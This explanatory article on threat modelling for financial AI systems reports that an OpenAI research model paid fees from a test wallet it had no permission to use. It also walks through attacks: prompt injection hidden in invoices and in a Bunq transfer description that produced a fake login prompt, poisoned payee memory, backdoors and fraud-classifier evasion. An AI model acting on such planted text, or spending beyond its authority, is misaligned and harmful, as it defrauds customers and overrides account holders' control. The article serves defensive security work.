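# Threat modelling for financial AI systems: how defenders anticipate attackers

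## Financial AI systems and what it means to think like an attacker

Threat modelling means working out, before an attack happens, who might attack a system, what they would want, how they would go about it and which safeguards would stop them. The result is a structured account called a threat model, which also covers what the defenders want to protect and what they assume to be safe. Software engineers developed the practice in the 1990s for ordinary programs.

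Banks, payment companies and brokers now have reason to apply threat modelling to financial AI systems, meaning those whose output moves money or determines whether it may move. Some of these systems have run for years without customers seeing them, while others went on sale to the public only in 2026.

### Four kinds of system

A fraud classifier estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. Suppose a card is used to buy groceries in Leeds and, ten minutes later, a laptop in another country. Before the second payment goes through, a classifier compares it with patterns of past fraud. According to Visa's *Security at network scale*, the classifier on Visa's network checks each transaction against more than 400 risk factors within milliseconds. Such a classifier can help stop a payment but cannot send one, so a thief wants the fraudulent payment to score as ordinary.

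A banking assistant answers customers' questions and helps them find what they need. In June 2026, Fifth Third, a bank in Cincinnati, added a navigational aid to its mobile app to reduce the number of steps this takes, as Crosman (2026) reported in *Fifth Third injects AI into its mobile app*. An aid like this barely belongs to the category, since the customer still makes any transaction. An assistant that can make a transfer itself is a financial agent, which is a financial AI system that runs on a language model, can call tools and can carry out transactions.

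Trading agents and payment agents are both of this type, and the American broker Robinhood announced one of each in May 2026. A customer can tell the trading agent to build a diversified portfolio or rebalance an existing one. It works from a separate account and can reach only the money the customer has deposited there, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). The payment agent buys things on the customer's credit card. Robinhood's announcement (2026) lists spending controls, previews of some trades and a way to switch an agent off at once. Manual approval of each card purchase is off unless the customer opts in.

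The industry has not agreed on whether to let such agents move money. Visa has partnered with OpenAI on payments by agents, and Mastercard has proposed a framework for machine payments, according to Pizzolato's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* (2026). Ant International offers businesses an account that agents can use under set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). But in a single week of October 2026, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab said that outside agents may not move their customers' money, though the banks still let authorised connections read balances. Schwab was turning away Meta's agent, Muse, dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

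### How much an agent may do alone

The word "agent" is loose enough to cover a chatbot and a machine with its own wallet. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review that sets out to systematise research on the security of agents in commerce, give a stricter definition. An autonomous financial agent is software powered by one or more language models that meets four conditions:

1. It maintains persistent state, including financial assets and the means to pay, such as a wallet, an account or delegated card credentials.
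2. It plans and executes financial transactions independently.
3. It needs no human approval for each transaction.
4. It interacts with outside systems such as payment networks, exchanges, blockchains and other agents.

The definition leaves out tools that wait for a person to confirm each trade, trading programs that follow fixed rules, and chatbots that advise but cannot act. It also leaves out the fraud classifier, which need not contain a language model. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy.

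| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, advisory | Analyses data and makes recommendations | Take every action |
| 1, supervised | Proposes transactions and executes pre-approved types within strict limits | Approve the exceptions |
| 2, delegated | Executes a broad range of transactions within policy constraints | Review from time to time |
| 3, fully autonomous | Manages a portfolio or a financial operation | Set high-level goals and constraints |

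Real products move along this scale depending on how they are configured. A single setting determines whether Robinhood's payment agent falls outside the definition, because the customer must approve every purchase, or comes close to Level 2, because the customer need not. A defender therefore has to ask how a given customer has configured an agent, and what happens if someone changes the configuration. OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which a language model can hold the private keys that authorise transfers out of a cryptocurrency wallet, is at the far end of the scale.

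Mao and colleagues concentrate on Levels 2 and 3, where they see risks that supervised systems do not have. Their evidence comes mostly from blockchains and agents that pay for services over the internet. They exclude traditional payment rails, so an ordinary bank can rely more on the levels than on their catalogue of attacks.

### How an agent comes to take data for instructions

An agent that pays a household's bills, for example, works in a loop. The software around the language model first assembles a text called the context, which contains the operator's instructions, the customer's request and a list of tools. The model continues this text by writing a call to a tool, which might be the one that reads the mailbox. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the emails to the context. The model then writes a call to the payment tool, with an amount and an account number. The software makes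 the payment and adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats until the bills are paid or the agent reaches a limit. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes the loop as planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state. Many agents also have a memory, such as a file of payees, that keeps information between sessions.

The model receives everything in a single stream of text, including what the customer wrote, what the bank wrote, and what outsiders wrote, such as a plumber's invoice. If the invoice contains hidden instructions for an AI reader, the agent may follow them as though they came from the customer. This is indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent later reads as data. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced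 the concept of indirect injection and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

Ordinary forgery differs from injection, though the two are easy to confuse. An agent, like a clerk, can read a forged invoice correctly and still pay the wrong account. An injected instruction changes the agent's task. It might tell the agent to send payment for the other bills to the attacker as well, or to save the attacker's account in memory as the plumber's, so that next month's payment also goes to the attacker without any further attack.

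Older software had a comparable weakness, SQL injection, and largely fixed it. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate so that the database never runs it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same fix for prompt injection. A language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from the text so far, and enforces no boundary between instructions and data. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that someone without them can steer.

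Developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that give its role, such as user, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and train models to rank the roles by authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how these tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from that activity. Since the words were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a real conversation and found that style overrode the tags. Passages written in the style of model reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as user text.

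This qualifies David C's account a little. The models in these experiments do represent who is speaking, but they infer it from cues that an attacker can imitate. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Those attempts aimed to steal files, so the percentages are not estimates of payment fraud rates, but an agent that pays bills reads outside text in the same way.

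The chance that injection succeeds depends on the model and on how many times the attacker tries. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Participants had the advantage of seeing the full conversation, which a criminal usually cannot see, but an attempt counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it. Even the lowest rate offers a bank limited reassurance. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker can send another invoice at very little cost.

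David C relays a design rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The bank would let a plumber only request payment, so an agent that has just read the plumber's invoice should also be able to only request payment. The rule is awkward for a bill-paying agent, whose job is to read invoices and then pay them.

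### Murphy and Satan

Defending a system against attackers is a different problem from making it survive accidents, which engineers have long known how to do. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, writes that a reliable program has to run on Murphy's computer, where things go wrong at random, while a secure program has to run on Satan's computer, where an intelligent adversary repeatedly makes them go wrong in the worst way at the worst time. The image comes from Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan’s Computer*, which is about cryptographic protocols. Such a protocol may consist of two to five messages, yet researchers kept finding errors in well-known ones years after publication, because an opponent could alter the messages at will.

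Suppose a fraud classifier handles a hundred equally common kinds of payment, and catches every fraud in ninety-nine of them and none in the last. If fraud were spread randomly across the kinds, the classifier would miss 1% of it. But a criminal who finds the hundredth kind will use only that one, and the classifier will miss all of their fraud. More generally, let *pᵢ* be the share of cases of kind *i* and *fᵢ* the failure rate for that kind. The failure rate for randomly distributed fraud is the average, Σ *pᵢfᵢ*, while an attacker who can choose the kind gets the largest *fᵢ*. Tests on past transactions estimate something like the average. Real criminals usually achieve a rate between the two, because searching for the weak spot takes time and may expose them.

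Adversarial thinking is the skill of looking for that maximum before the attacker does. A common definition, the ability to think like a hacker, is not much help in teaching it. In *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, Hamman and Hopkinson (2016) break it into three abilities, based on the psychologist Robert Sternberg's division of intelligence into analytical, creative and practical parts.

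Technological capability means knowing in detail how the system works. A buffer overflow attack, for example, requires close knowledge of how programs use memory. An unconventional perspective means seeing uses that the designers never considered. In a 1980s break-in, first recounted by the astronomer Clifford Stoll, the intruder noticed that a text editor's mail feature moved files between directories, and used it to "mail" a program into the system's own directory. Strategic reasoning covers choosing targets, planning, hiding and anticipating the defenders. The same intruder altered logs and left back doors so that he could return after the owners had fixed the flaw.

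For an attacker targeting the bill-paying agent, the first ability means knowing that emails enter the model's context. The second means realising that an invoice can contain instructions for the model as well as charges. The third might mean keeping each theft below the amount that would prompt the bank to phone the customer.

The account does not fit finance perfectly. Hamman and Hopkinson call a hacker without technical expertise a nonstarter, but Greshake and colleagues point out that prompt injection costs little and needs less technical skill than earlier attacks on machine learning. Hamman and Hopkinson also had in mind outsiders who break into networks, which a customer who lies to a refund assistant does not do. They leave motive for future work, although it is often the best clue a defender has when money is at stake.

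### What money changes

Financial systems shorten what security specialists call monetization, the step that turns access or control into money the attacker can keep. Someone who redirects a payment already has the money or is one step from it, while someone who steals a company's documents still has to find a buyer. Monetization can even happen at a distance. Mao and colleagues describe an attacker who plants instructions in a news article, waits for a trading agent to read it, and profits from the resulting trade.

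Mistakes are also hard to undo. Confirmed blockchain transfers have no dispute procedure like the one for card purchases, and money sent by instant bank transfer may leave the receiving account within minutes. The periodic review at Level 2 may therefore find a theft too late to reverse it. The usual fraud alerts may not catch the theft either, because an agent that follows a planted instruction uses the customer's real credentials. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Pape (2026) reported that two industry leaders told a banking conference in June 2026 that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer.

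Attackers have also changed since Stoll's lone intruder. Hamman and Hopkinson describe today's cybercrime as very different from that of the 1980s in motivation, scale and organisation. In financial crime, groups can specialise. One may steal credentials, another may recruit the holders of the accounts that receive the money, and a third may launder it. A defender who imagines one person doing everything will tend to overestimate the skill that any single attacker needs.

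The law also requires financial firms to know who their customers are and watch for money laundering. In the United States, they must report large cash transactions and suspicious activity. Mao and colleagues note that these rules assume a human account holder. When an agent controls the account, the customer might be whoever deployed it, the company behind the model or the developer of the framework, and a launderer can exploit that uncertainty. The researchers propose that the deployer prove its identity and the platform operator do the monitoring. For threat modelling, these legal duties mean that an attack can do serious harm even when no customer loses money.

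### Four questions

Most modern threat modelling hangs on four questions, which Adam Shostack, a consultant who worked on the subject at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, words them as follows:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

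People often change the first question to "What are we building?", which he advises against. A bank that adds an agent to its app is working on the agent, the tools it can call and the text it reads. "Building" suggests that the team must also analyse the underlying payment system, which may be decades old and expensive to change. Teams usually answer the question with a sketch of how data moves. For the bill-paying agent, the sketch would show the mailbox, the model, the memory and the payment tool.

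The second question is worded plainly so that both executives and engineers can answer it. Here the answers would include the planted instruction, the false account number, the corrupted list of payees, and the customer who authorised a payment and now denies it.

For the third, Shostack lists four responses: mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. The bank could cap the agent's daily spending, remove its ability to add new payees, or accept small losses. The four American banks that refuse outside agents have chosen to eliminate that risk. PYMNTS reports that Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers, so it seems to be preparing to transfer some of the risk.

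The fourth question is whether the work was both effective and efficient. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by a group of practitioners, softens it to "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack concedes that this wording suits beginners, but he thinks it draws attention away from long-term results, such as whether tests and incident reports turn up fewer problems over time.

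Because the four questions don't list specific attacks, a team that has never heard of prompt injection can answer all of them sincerely and still miss it. This is why people developed more structured methods for answering the second question. How much of a system each team should examine is also disputed. Shostack wants each team to examine the part it is working on, and suspects that ever-larger views of a system yield fewer findings anyone can act on. Mao and colleagues hold that the characteristic failures of financial agents cross from one part to another. For example, text that the mailbox team considers harmless can lead to a transfer that the payments team considers authorised, so the money could be lost even if both teams did their own work well.

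## Describing the attacker: goal, knowledge, capability and access

A plumber's invoice with hidden instructions is a serious danger if any stranger can email the customer. If the agent reads only bills that the bank has fetched from registered suppliers, the same invoice is hardly a danger at all. The agent is identical in both cases, and only the attacker's reach differs. Defenders write such assumptions down in an attacker model, the part of a threat model that states four things about an attacker:

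- the goal, meaning what the attacker wants to happen, and to whom
- the knowledge the attacker has of the system, its data and its defences
- the capability, meaning what the attacker can produce or alter, within what constraints and how many times
- the access, meaning the points at which the attacker can feed something into the system or watch what comes out

Much of the literature treats access as part of capability. Separating them is useful in finance, because people often have one without the other. For example, a skilled forger may have no access to a customer's mailbox, while the customer's teenage son may have access to the customer's unlocked phone but no relevant skills.

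### From spam filters to fraud detectors

These fields come from research on attacks against machine learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the subject, traces it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam message past a simple filter while keeping it readable.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorts attacks along three axes. The first separates causative attacks, which alter the data a system learns from, from exploratory attacks, which leave the learning alone and look for mistakes the system already makes. The second separates attacks on integrity, which get something harmful past the system, from attacks on availability, which cause so many errors that the system becomes useless. The third is whether the attack is targeted at one particular case or indiscriminate, meaning any case that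 works will do. A thief who tries stolen cards until a purchase passes mounts an exploratory, indiscriminate attack on integrity.

In finance, competitors could have a motive for availability attacks. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an unscrupulous merchant who wants a rival's web traffic blocked as hostile. Getting the rival's card sales declined as fraud would serve the same purpose.

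The axes describe attacks better than attackers. In the 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues define a threat model as a profile of attackers, but the profile covers motivation and capabilities rather than knowledge. They mostly assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm and often something about the data, because overestimating an attacker is safer than underestimating one.

Biggio and Roli describe the attacker's knowledge separately, as θ = (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*). For a fraud classifier, *D* is the set of past payments, each marked genuine or fraudulent. *X* is the set of features computed from a payment, such as the amount or the time since the last purchase. *f* is the kind of learning algorithm, and *w* is the set of numbers that training produced. A white-box attacker knows all four. A gray-box attacker typically knows *X* and *f* and has to estimate the rest, which gives θ =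 (*D̂*, *X*, *f*, *ŵ*), where the hat marks an estimate. To get the estimates, the attacker collects similar payments elsewhere and trains a surrogate classifier on them. The attacker then finds payments that fool the surrogate and hopes they will fool the bank's classifier too.

A black-box attacker has to estimate how the system works, but Biggio and Roli point out that even this attacker knows something about it. Anyone probing a fraud classifier, for example, knows that it was trained on payment data and can guess that amounts and locations matter.

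In their scheme, capability includes the limits on what the attacker can change. If *D_c* is the attacker's starting material, Φ(*D_c*) is the set of versions the attacker could turn it into. The best attack is the *D′* in Φ(*D_c*) that maximises *A*(*D′*, θ), where *A* measures how well *D′* serves the attacker's goal. A defender who can write down *A*, θ and Φ can search for that attack before a criminal does. In finance, Φ can be quite small. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that doctored company accounts must still add up and manipulated trading data must respect limits on liquidity.

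### How much does a card thief know?

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) specifies the goal, knowledge, capability and access of a thief with stolen or cloned cards. It splits the features of each transaction into three groups, *x* = ⟨*x_c*, *x_k*, *x_u*⟩. The thief controls *x_c*, such as the amount, and knows but cannot change *x_k*, such as the card number. The thief cannot see *x_u*, which consists mainly of summaries that the bank computes from the past use of the card and the terminal. The detector returns *f*(*x*) = 1 to block the transaction and the card, or 0 to let the payment pass. The thief wants to get as many payments as possible past the detector in a limited number of rounds.

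This thief differs from the attackers in most research, who target image recognition. Those attackers usually keep their changes too small for a person to notice. The thief does not need to, because human investigators see only the few payments that the system rates most suspicious. Image attackers can also query the classifier many times before the real attack, but each of the thief's queries is a real purchase, and a refusal may mean losing a card. The thief therefore has to balance searching for a better pattern against using one that already works. Lunghi and colleagues wrote a program that learns this balance by trial and error, and it was effective against two detection systems on three datasets.

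Researchers disagree about how much knowledge to assume the attacker has. Earlier researchers studying attacks on fraud detectors assumed that the attacker could see a victim's past transactions through malware on the victim's device. Lunghi and colleagues object that installing such malware is much harder than stealing a card, so few criminals could do it at scale. *FRAUDability* (2023) describes a gray-box attacker who trains a surrogate detector to find the customers who are easiest to defraud, but Lunghi and colleagues think most criminals would struggle to get the labelled fraud data this requires.

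However, an old rule of computer security is that defenders should expect secrets to leak. A bank can test its system against both an attacker with perfect knowledge and one with the knowledge a real attacker is likely to have, as long as it records which assumption produced each result. Biggio and Roli explain that assuming perfect knowledge gives an upper bound on the damage. Assuming likely knowledge gives a better guide to what will go wrong this year.

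A similar dispute over poisoning, the corruption of what a model learns from, is about access. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) plays down the danger because outsiders generally cannot get at the training set, and even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to submit enough transactions to shift a model that learns from so many. Yet six of the seventeen attack types in the survey by Zeng and colleagues are forms of poisoning. Several of these target federated learning, in which institutions train a shared model by sending in updates instead of their data. A criminal who controls one participant can tamper with the updates directly, without buying anything. So poisoning may be a remote worry for a bank while it trains alone but become a pressing one once it joins a shared scheme.

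### The NIST taxonomy, applied to a classifier and an agent

The standard vocabulary now comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, published in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge. It keeps the three levels of knowledge and treats predictive systems, such as fraud classifiers, separately from generative ones, such as language models. An attacker may aim to break a predictive system's availability, integrity or privacy. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on what the system will produce.

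The usual attack on a fraud classifier is evasion. The attacker shapes a payment, perhaps by splitting a large purchase into small ones, so that the classifier scores it as ordinary. Poisoning happens earlier, during training. In one kind of poisoning, called a backdoor, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data, such as a rare combination of amount and merchant, and then uses the same pattern in a later payment. This requires control of both the training data and the later input.

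Privacy attackers query the model, for example to find out whether a particular person's records were in the training data or to build a working copy of the model. Misuse is not listed as a goal for predictive systems, since a fraud score alone is of little use to outsiders. The nearest equivalent is probably a gang making tiny purchases at a shop to find out which stolen card numbers still work.

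With an agent, prompt injection takes the place of evasion, and the attacker's access determines which kind is possible. Direct injection requires query access, the ability to type to the model. Indirect injection requires what Vassilev and colleagues call resource control, the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will read, and the victim is often the agent's own user. Either kind may violate integrity by causing the agent to pay the wrong account. An attack on availability can use planted text saying that a bill-paying agent is not allowed to use its payment tool, which stops the payments and leaves the agent's owner with late fees. A privacy attack might make the agent forward the customer's statements to a stranger.

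Attackers poison agents mostly through suppliers. A bank that builds on another company's model may inherit a backdoor, and researchers have found backdoors that survive the buyer's further training. In a misuse attack, a scammer could get a bank's assistant to write a fraudulent letter in the bank's style.

Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform, such as a break-in at the server that hosts the model, to ordinary cybersecurity. That boundary is sensible for a taxonomy of machine learning, but a thief has no reason to attack only the model.

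### Enablers and outcomes

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's survey of the attack surface of agents divides seven attack goals into enablers and outcomes, which is closer to attackers' motives than naming the security property they violate, such as integrity. Enablers widen the attacker's reach, and include gaining extra privileges, planting something that persists between sessions, and compromising a supplier. Outcomes are the harm itself, such as data theft, fraud, and running up the victim's costs or exhausting its resources. Making the agent break its rules can be either, depending on what follows. For example, a planted instruction might get the agent to save the attacker's account number under a plumber's name. That is an enabler, and the outcome is that the plumber's next monthly payment goes to the attacker.

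Whether a goal is an outcome or a step towards one can depend on the system. The survey treats data theft as an outcome, but a thief who steals bank statements may want them only to impersonate the customer. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar point about copying a model, which is often a step towards a stronger attack. In finance, a workable test for an outcome is whether, once the attacker achieves the goal, somebody has lost money, goods or private information, or the firm has broken a law, for example by passing on laundered funds.

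A financial threat model has to follow each attack to its outcome, because the possible loss can't be judged from the enabler alone. An attacker who can inject instructions into an agent might cause no loss, if the agent can only report opening hours, or might take everything in the account. A team that stops its analysis at the injection can't tell whether the problem deserves a week's work or a year's. It will also overlook safeguards that act later in the attack, such as a one-day delay on first payments to a new payee, which can prevent the loss even after an injection has succeeded.

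Starting from the outcome also reveals attacks that need no trick against the model. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) makes this point about research on classifiers, arguing that a study of labelling errors may miss something important about a system's security if the attacker has an easier way to reach the goal than causing such an error. For example, a team that listed only "prompt injection" as a threat could fix every injection and still pay the forger who sends its bill-paying agent a plausible false invoice.

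The drawback of this rule is that teams may drop enabling attacks that have no obvious next step. For example, the theft of a fraud classifier does no immediate harm. It is better to keep such an entry, add the most likely outcome, and state that the outcome is a guess.

### Five attackers

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish five classes of adversary: an outsider without privileges, a provider of malicious content, a supply-chain attacker, an insider, and a compromised outside service. These classes mostly describe the attacker's position relative to the agent. Banks also need profiles that separate attackers by motive, because a customer who lies about her own purchases would otherwise fall into the first class with every stranger on the internet.

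The table profiles five invented people who might attack the bill-paying agent, assuming it can also shop. The last column lists the safeguard that seems to matter most in each case.

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Capability | Access | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside fraudster | A payment to an account the fraudster controls | How such agents work in general | Convincing invoices in large numbers | The customer's mailbox | The customer confirms new payees outside the agent |
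| Dishonest customer | Keep the goods and recover the money | Own instructions, settings and history | A few believable complaints | The agent, its settings and the dispute process | A signed record of what the customer authorised |
| Dishonest merchant | Overcharge, or sell something the customer did not ask for | What agents buy and which payments fail | Prices, product descriptions and invoices | The product page and the checkout | Ordinary software compares the charge with the approved order |
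| Insider or supplier | A share of what an accomplice receives | Nearly everything | Changes to limits, models or logs | The bank's systems, or updates to them | A second person must approve each change |
| State-backed thief | A very large sum, moved beyond recovery | Little at first, much more after months | Skilled staff, patience and several routes at once | None at first, later a compromised supplier | A cap on outflow across all customers |

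The dishonest customer knows the otherwise hidden features *x_u* because the history is her own. She hardly needs that knowledge, since a fraud classifier checks whether a payment looks like the customer's, and hers really is. The bank therefore needs evidence rather than a better score. The Agent Payments Protocol, a scheme for purchases by agents, has the user sign a record called a mandate to provide that evidence.

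Lunghi and colleagues observe that a thief would need to control a terminal to manipulate features based on its history, which makes such attacks harder. A dishonest merchant already owns a terminal, so the bank has to compare merchants with one another, for instance by their complaint rates. The merchant also sees which payments fail. In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues warn that an attacker can use replies such as "Request denied" to map what a system will accept, and that a few well-chosen probes may be enough for someone who knows the learning algorithm. Giving merchants no reason for a refusal is an easy precaution, but it does not protect against an insider who can read the rules.

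A daily spending limit enforced outside the model constrains both the fraudster and the merchant, however cleverly they write. An insider can raise the limit, so the safeguard also has to cover the people who are allowed to change it and the logs that would record the change. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mention insiders who switch off logging before an attack.

The state-backed thief differs from other attackers in capability, and can put months of skilled work into an attack. One household's agent is not worth that effort, but the company that supplies software to every household's agent may be. Suppose each agent can spend at most £500 a day, which is a tolerable risk for any one family. If someone corrupts an update sent to two million customers' agents, losses could reach £1 billion a day without any agent exceeding its limit, so the bank also needs a limit on total spending across all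 agents.

Sometimes only the attacker's goal changes. If the outside fraudster wants to launder money through a bank account in his own name, asking the account holder to confirm each new payee is useless, because he is the account holder and will confirm. The bank has to look for patterns across accounts.

An attacker profile applies only to a particular system at a particular time. A trading agent that reads social media gives anyone with a public account access to its inputs, and criminals change their methods once a safeguard starts to cost them money.

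### Hard cases

A customer might tell her agent to buy a £900 sofa, regret it, and report that she never gave the instruction. The NIST taxonomy does not cover this, because the agent did as she asked and nobody interfered with the model. The four fields describe it well enough, since she is the dishonest customer in the table.

A customer whose agent obeyed a planted instruction would make the same complaint, and so would one who had forgotten the order. The bank cannot observe anyone's goal, but it can record what the customer approved and what the agent read before it paid. Comparing the profiles shows why it needs both records. Even perfect records will leave some disputes unresolved. If a customer asked for "a sofa like my sister's", the parties may agree on every word of the instruction and still disagree about whether the agent followed it.

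A criminal's agent that works through the night with no human at the keyboard mostly changes the entries in the attacker description, not the fields themselves. The goal is still the criminal's, while the other fields describe the agent. The program that Lunghi and colleagues built is a simple forerunner. It proposes a payment, sees whether the payment passes and adjusts the next one without a person choosing any of them. Boredom and working hours no longer limit the attacker, so tedious forms and long telephone queues protect less than they did. Limits tied to something scarce, such as cards or verified accounts, remain effective. The knowledge field should cover what the agent knows at the start and whatever it could learn in the attempts it is allowed.

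The hardest case to describe is one with no attacker. Grigera Naón (2026) reports such a case in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*. OpenAI disclosed that an internal research model, asked to get a trading app running on a test network, had paid the fees from a test wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real-world value, but OpenAI concluded that a model can substitute its own judgement about harm for the account holder's permission.

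There is a good argument for including such behaviour in a threat model, because the account holder loses control of the funds just as in a theft, and many of the same safeguards apply, such as keeping credentials out of the agent's reach and enforcing spending limits outside the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun already advise operators to treat the model as an untrusted component and to assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. A defender who accepts this has already done most of what is needed to guard against such behaviour. But a team that traces only hostile inputs would miss it, because no hostile input is involved.

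The objection is that an agent's malfunctions differ from attacks and need a separate analysis. Vassilev and colleagues exclude design flaws that cause failures without an adversary. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), an earlier statement of the goal, knowledge and capability scheme, assumes an adversary who acts rationally towards a goal. Attacker models are meant to find the worst thing a hostile person could choose to do, and an agent trying to finish a task is not looking for that. If every malfunction counts as an attack, the list of attacks fills up with misread amounts and duplicate payments. A bank can use its logs to estimate how often these errors happen, but it cannot safely estimate criminal attacks the same way.

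The objection is right about misread amounts. It fits the wallet case less well, because the model was trying to get past an obstacle, as an attacker does, rather than failing at random, even though its goal was to complete its task. A reasonable boundary would leave ordinary errors to reliability testing and add a sixth profile to the threat model for the bank's own agent. The agent's goal is to finish its task, its knowledge is whatever it has read, its capability is whatever its tools can do, and its access includes every credential it can find.

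## Finding where an attack can enter: assets, trust boundaries and threat categories

An attacker profile describes who might attack a system. To find out where that person could get in, defenders draw a map of the system and question it one crossing at a time. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. List the assets, meaning whatever an attacker would want or the bank cannot afford to lose. A banking assistant's assets include the customer's money, statements and login details. They also include the customer's belief that a message inside the bank's app comes from the bank, which is easy to overlook.
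2. Draw the data flows. A data-flow diagram shows outside parties such as customers and merchants, the programs that process data, the places that store it, and an arrow for every movement of data between them.
3. Mark the trust boundaries, the lines where data or commands pass between parties that the bank trusts to different degrees.
4. Ask the same set of questions wherever an arrow crosses a boundary.

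The repetition is deliberate, because a team left to itself tends to look for attacks it already knows, at points it already worries about. The fixed questions also require it to consider possibilities such as a merchant denying having sent an invoice, even if nobody on the team has seen that happen.

### STRIDE and PASTA

The best-known set of questions is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced at Microsoft in 1999. Each letter stands for a category of threat that violates one property a secure system should have.

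| Category | What the attacker does | Property violated | Financial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | Authenticity | A thief opens a banking assistant with a stolen passcode |
| Tampering | Changes data or software without permission | Integrity | An intruder edits the list of payees, and the rent goes to another account |
| Repudiation | Acts, then credibly denies it | Non-repudiation | An investor disowns a losing trade, and the broker has no record of the order |
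| Information disclosure | Sees something private | Confidentiality | A refund assistant reveals another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Stops the system from working | Availability | A rival floods a shop's payment agent with requests on its busiest day |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers nobody granted | Authorisation | An employee with read-only access gets an assistant to approve a payment |

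The categories overlap. A thief who logs in with a stolen passcode is both spoofing a user and gaining privileges. The label matters little as long as the threat is listed.

A bigger difficulty is that STRIDE does not rank threats. A diagram with thirty crossings can yield 180 entries, with no indication of which would cost money. PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, addresses this by putting the search for threats in the middle of a longer procedure. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) lists its seven stages: define the objectives, define the technical scope, break the application into parts, analyse threats, analyse weaknesses, model attacks, and assess risk and impact.

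STRIDE can serve as PASTA's fourth stage. PASTA adds an opening statement of what the business is trying to protect, a study of what attackers want, and a final ranking by likely loss. Huang objects that PASTA takes a lot of time and labour and may not suit teams that change their software often. A bank could use only the first and last stages and still get much of the benefit.

### A €0.02 transfer to a Bunq customer

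Bunq is a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers and an AI assistant in its app. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe how their security firm, Blue41, attacked a customer through the assistant. A tester sent the customer €0.02 and hid instructions in the transfer's description field. The customer later asked the assistant a routine question, such as "Show me my recent transactions". The assistant fetched the transactions, read the planted text along with them, and showed the customer a request to log in again that appeared to come from the bank.

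The attacker needed no malware or access to the customer's phone, and the trigger was an everyday question. Bunq's March 2026 press release, *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots*, lists "How much did I spend on groceries this month?" among the most common questions, and an assistant can hardly answer that without looking at transactions.

This is Blue41's account of its own work. The company sells software that monitors how AI agents behave, and monitoring is one of the four remedies it recommends. Vissers and Van hamme describe a controlled demonstration but don't give the number of attempts or a success rate. They report that Blue41 and Bunq checked the fix together, but Bunq appears to have published nothing about the flaw. Another version of Blue41's post leaves out Bunq's name and gives the transfer as €0.01 in a caption and €0.02 in the text. The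 attack remains plausible because it uses ordinary indirect prompt injection, but nobody outside the two companies has confirmed the details.

The design of Finn, the assistant, is better documented. In *How bunq handles 97% of support with Amazon Bedrock*, Kleppe, who leads machine-learning engineering at Bunq, describes a coordinating agent that receives each question and passes it to one of three to five main agents, which can call on specialists to analyse transactions or find documents. A database holds the conversation history. Vissers and Van hamme do not say which version of Finn they tested, so the following sketch keeps to the outline both accounts share.

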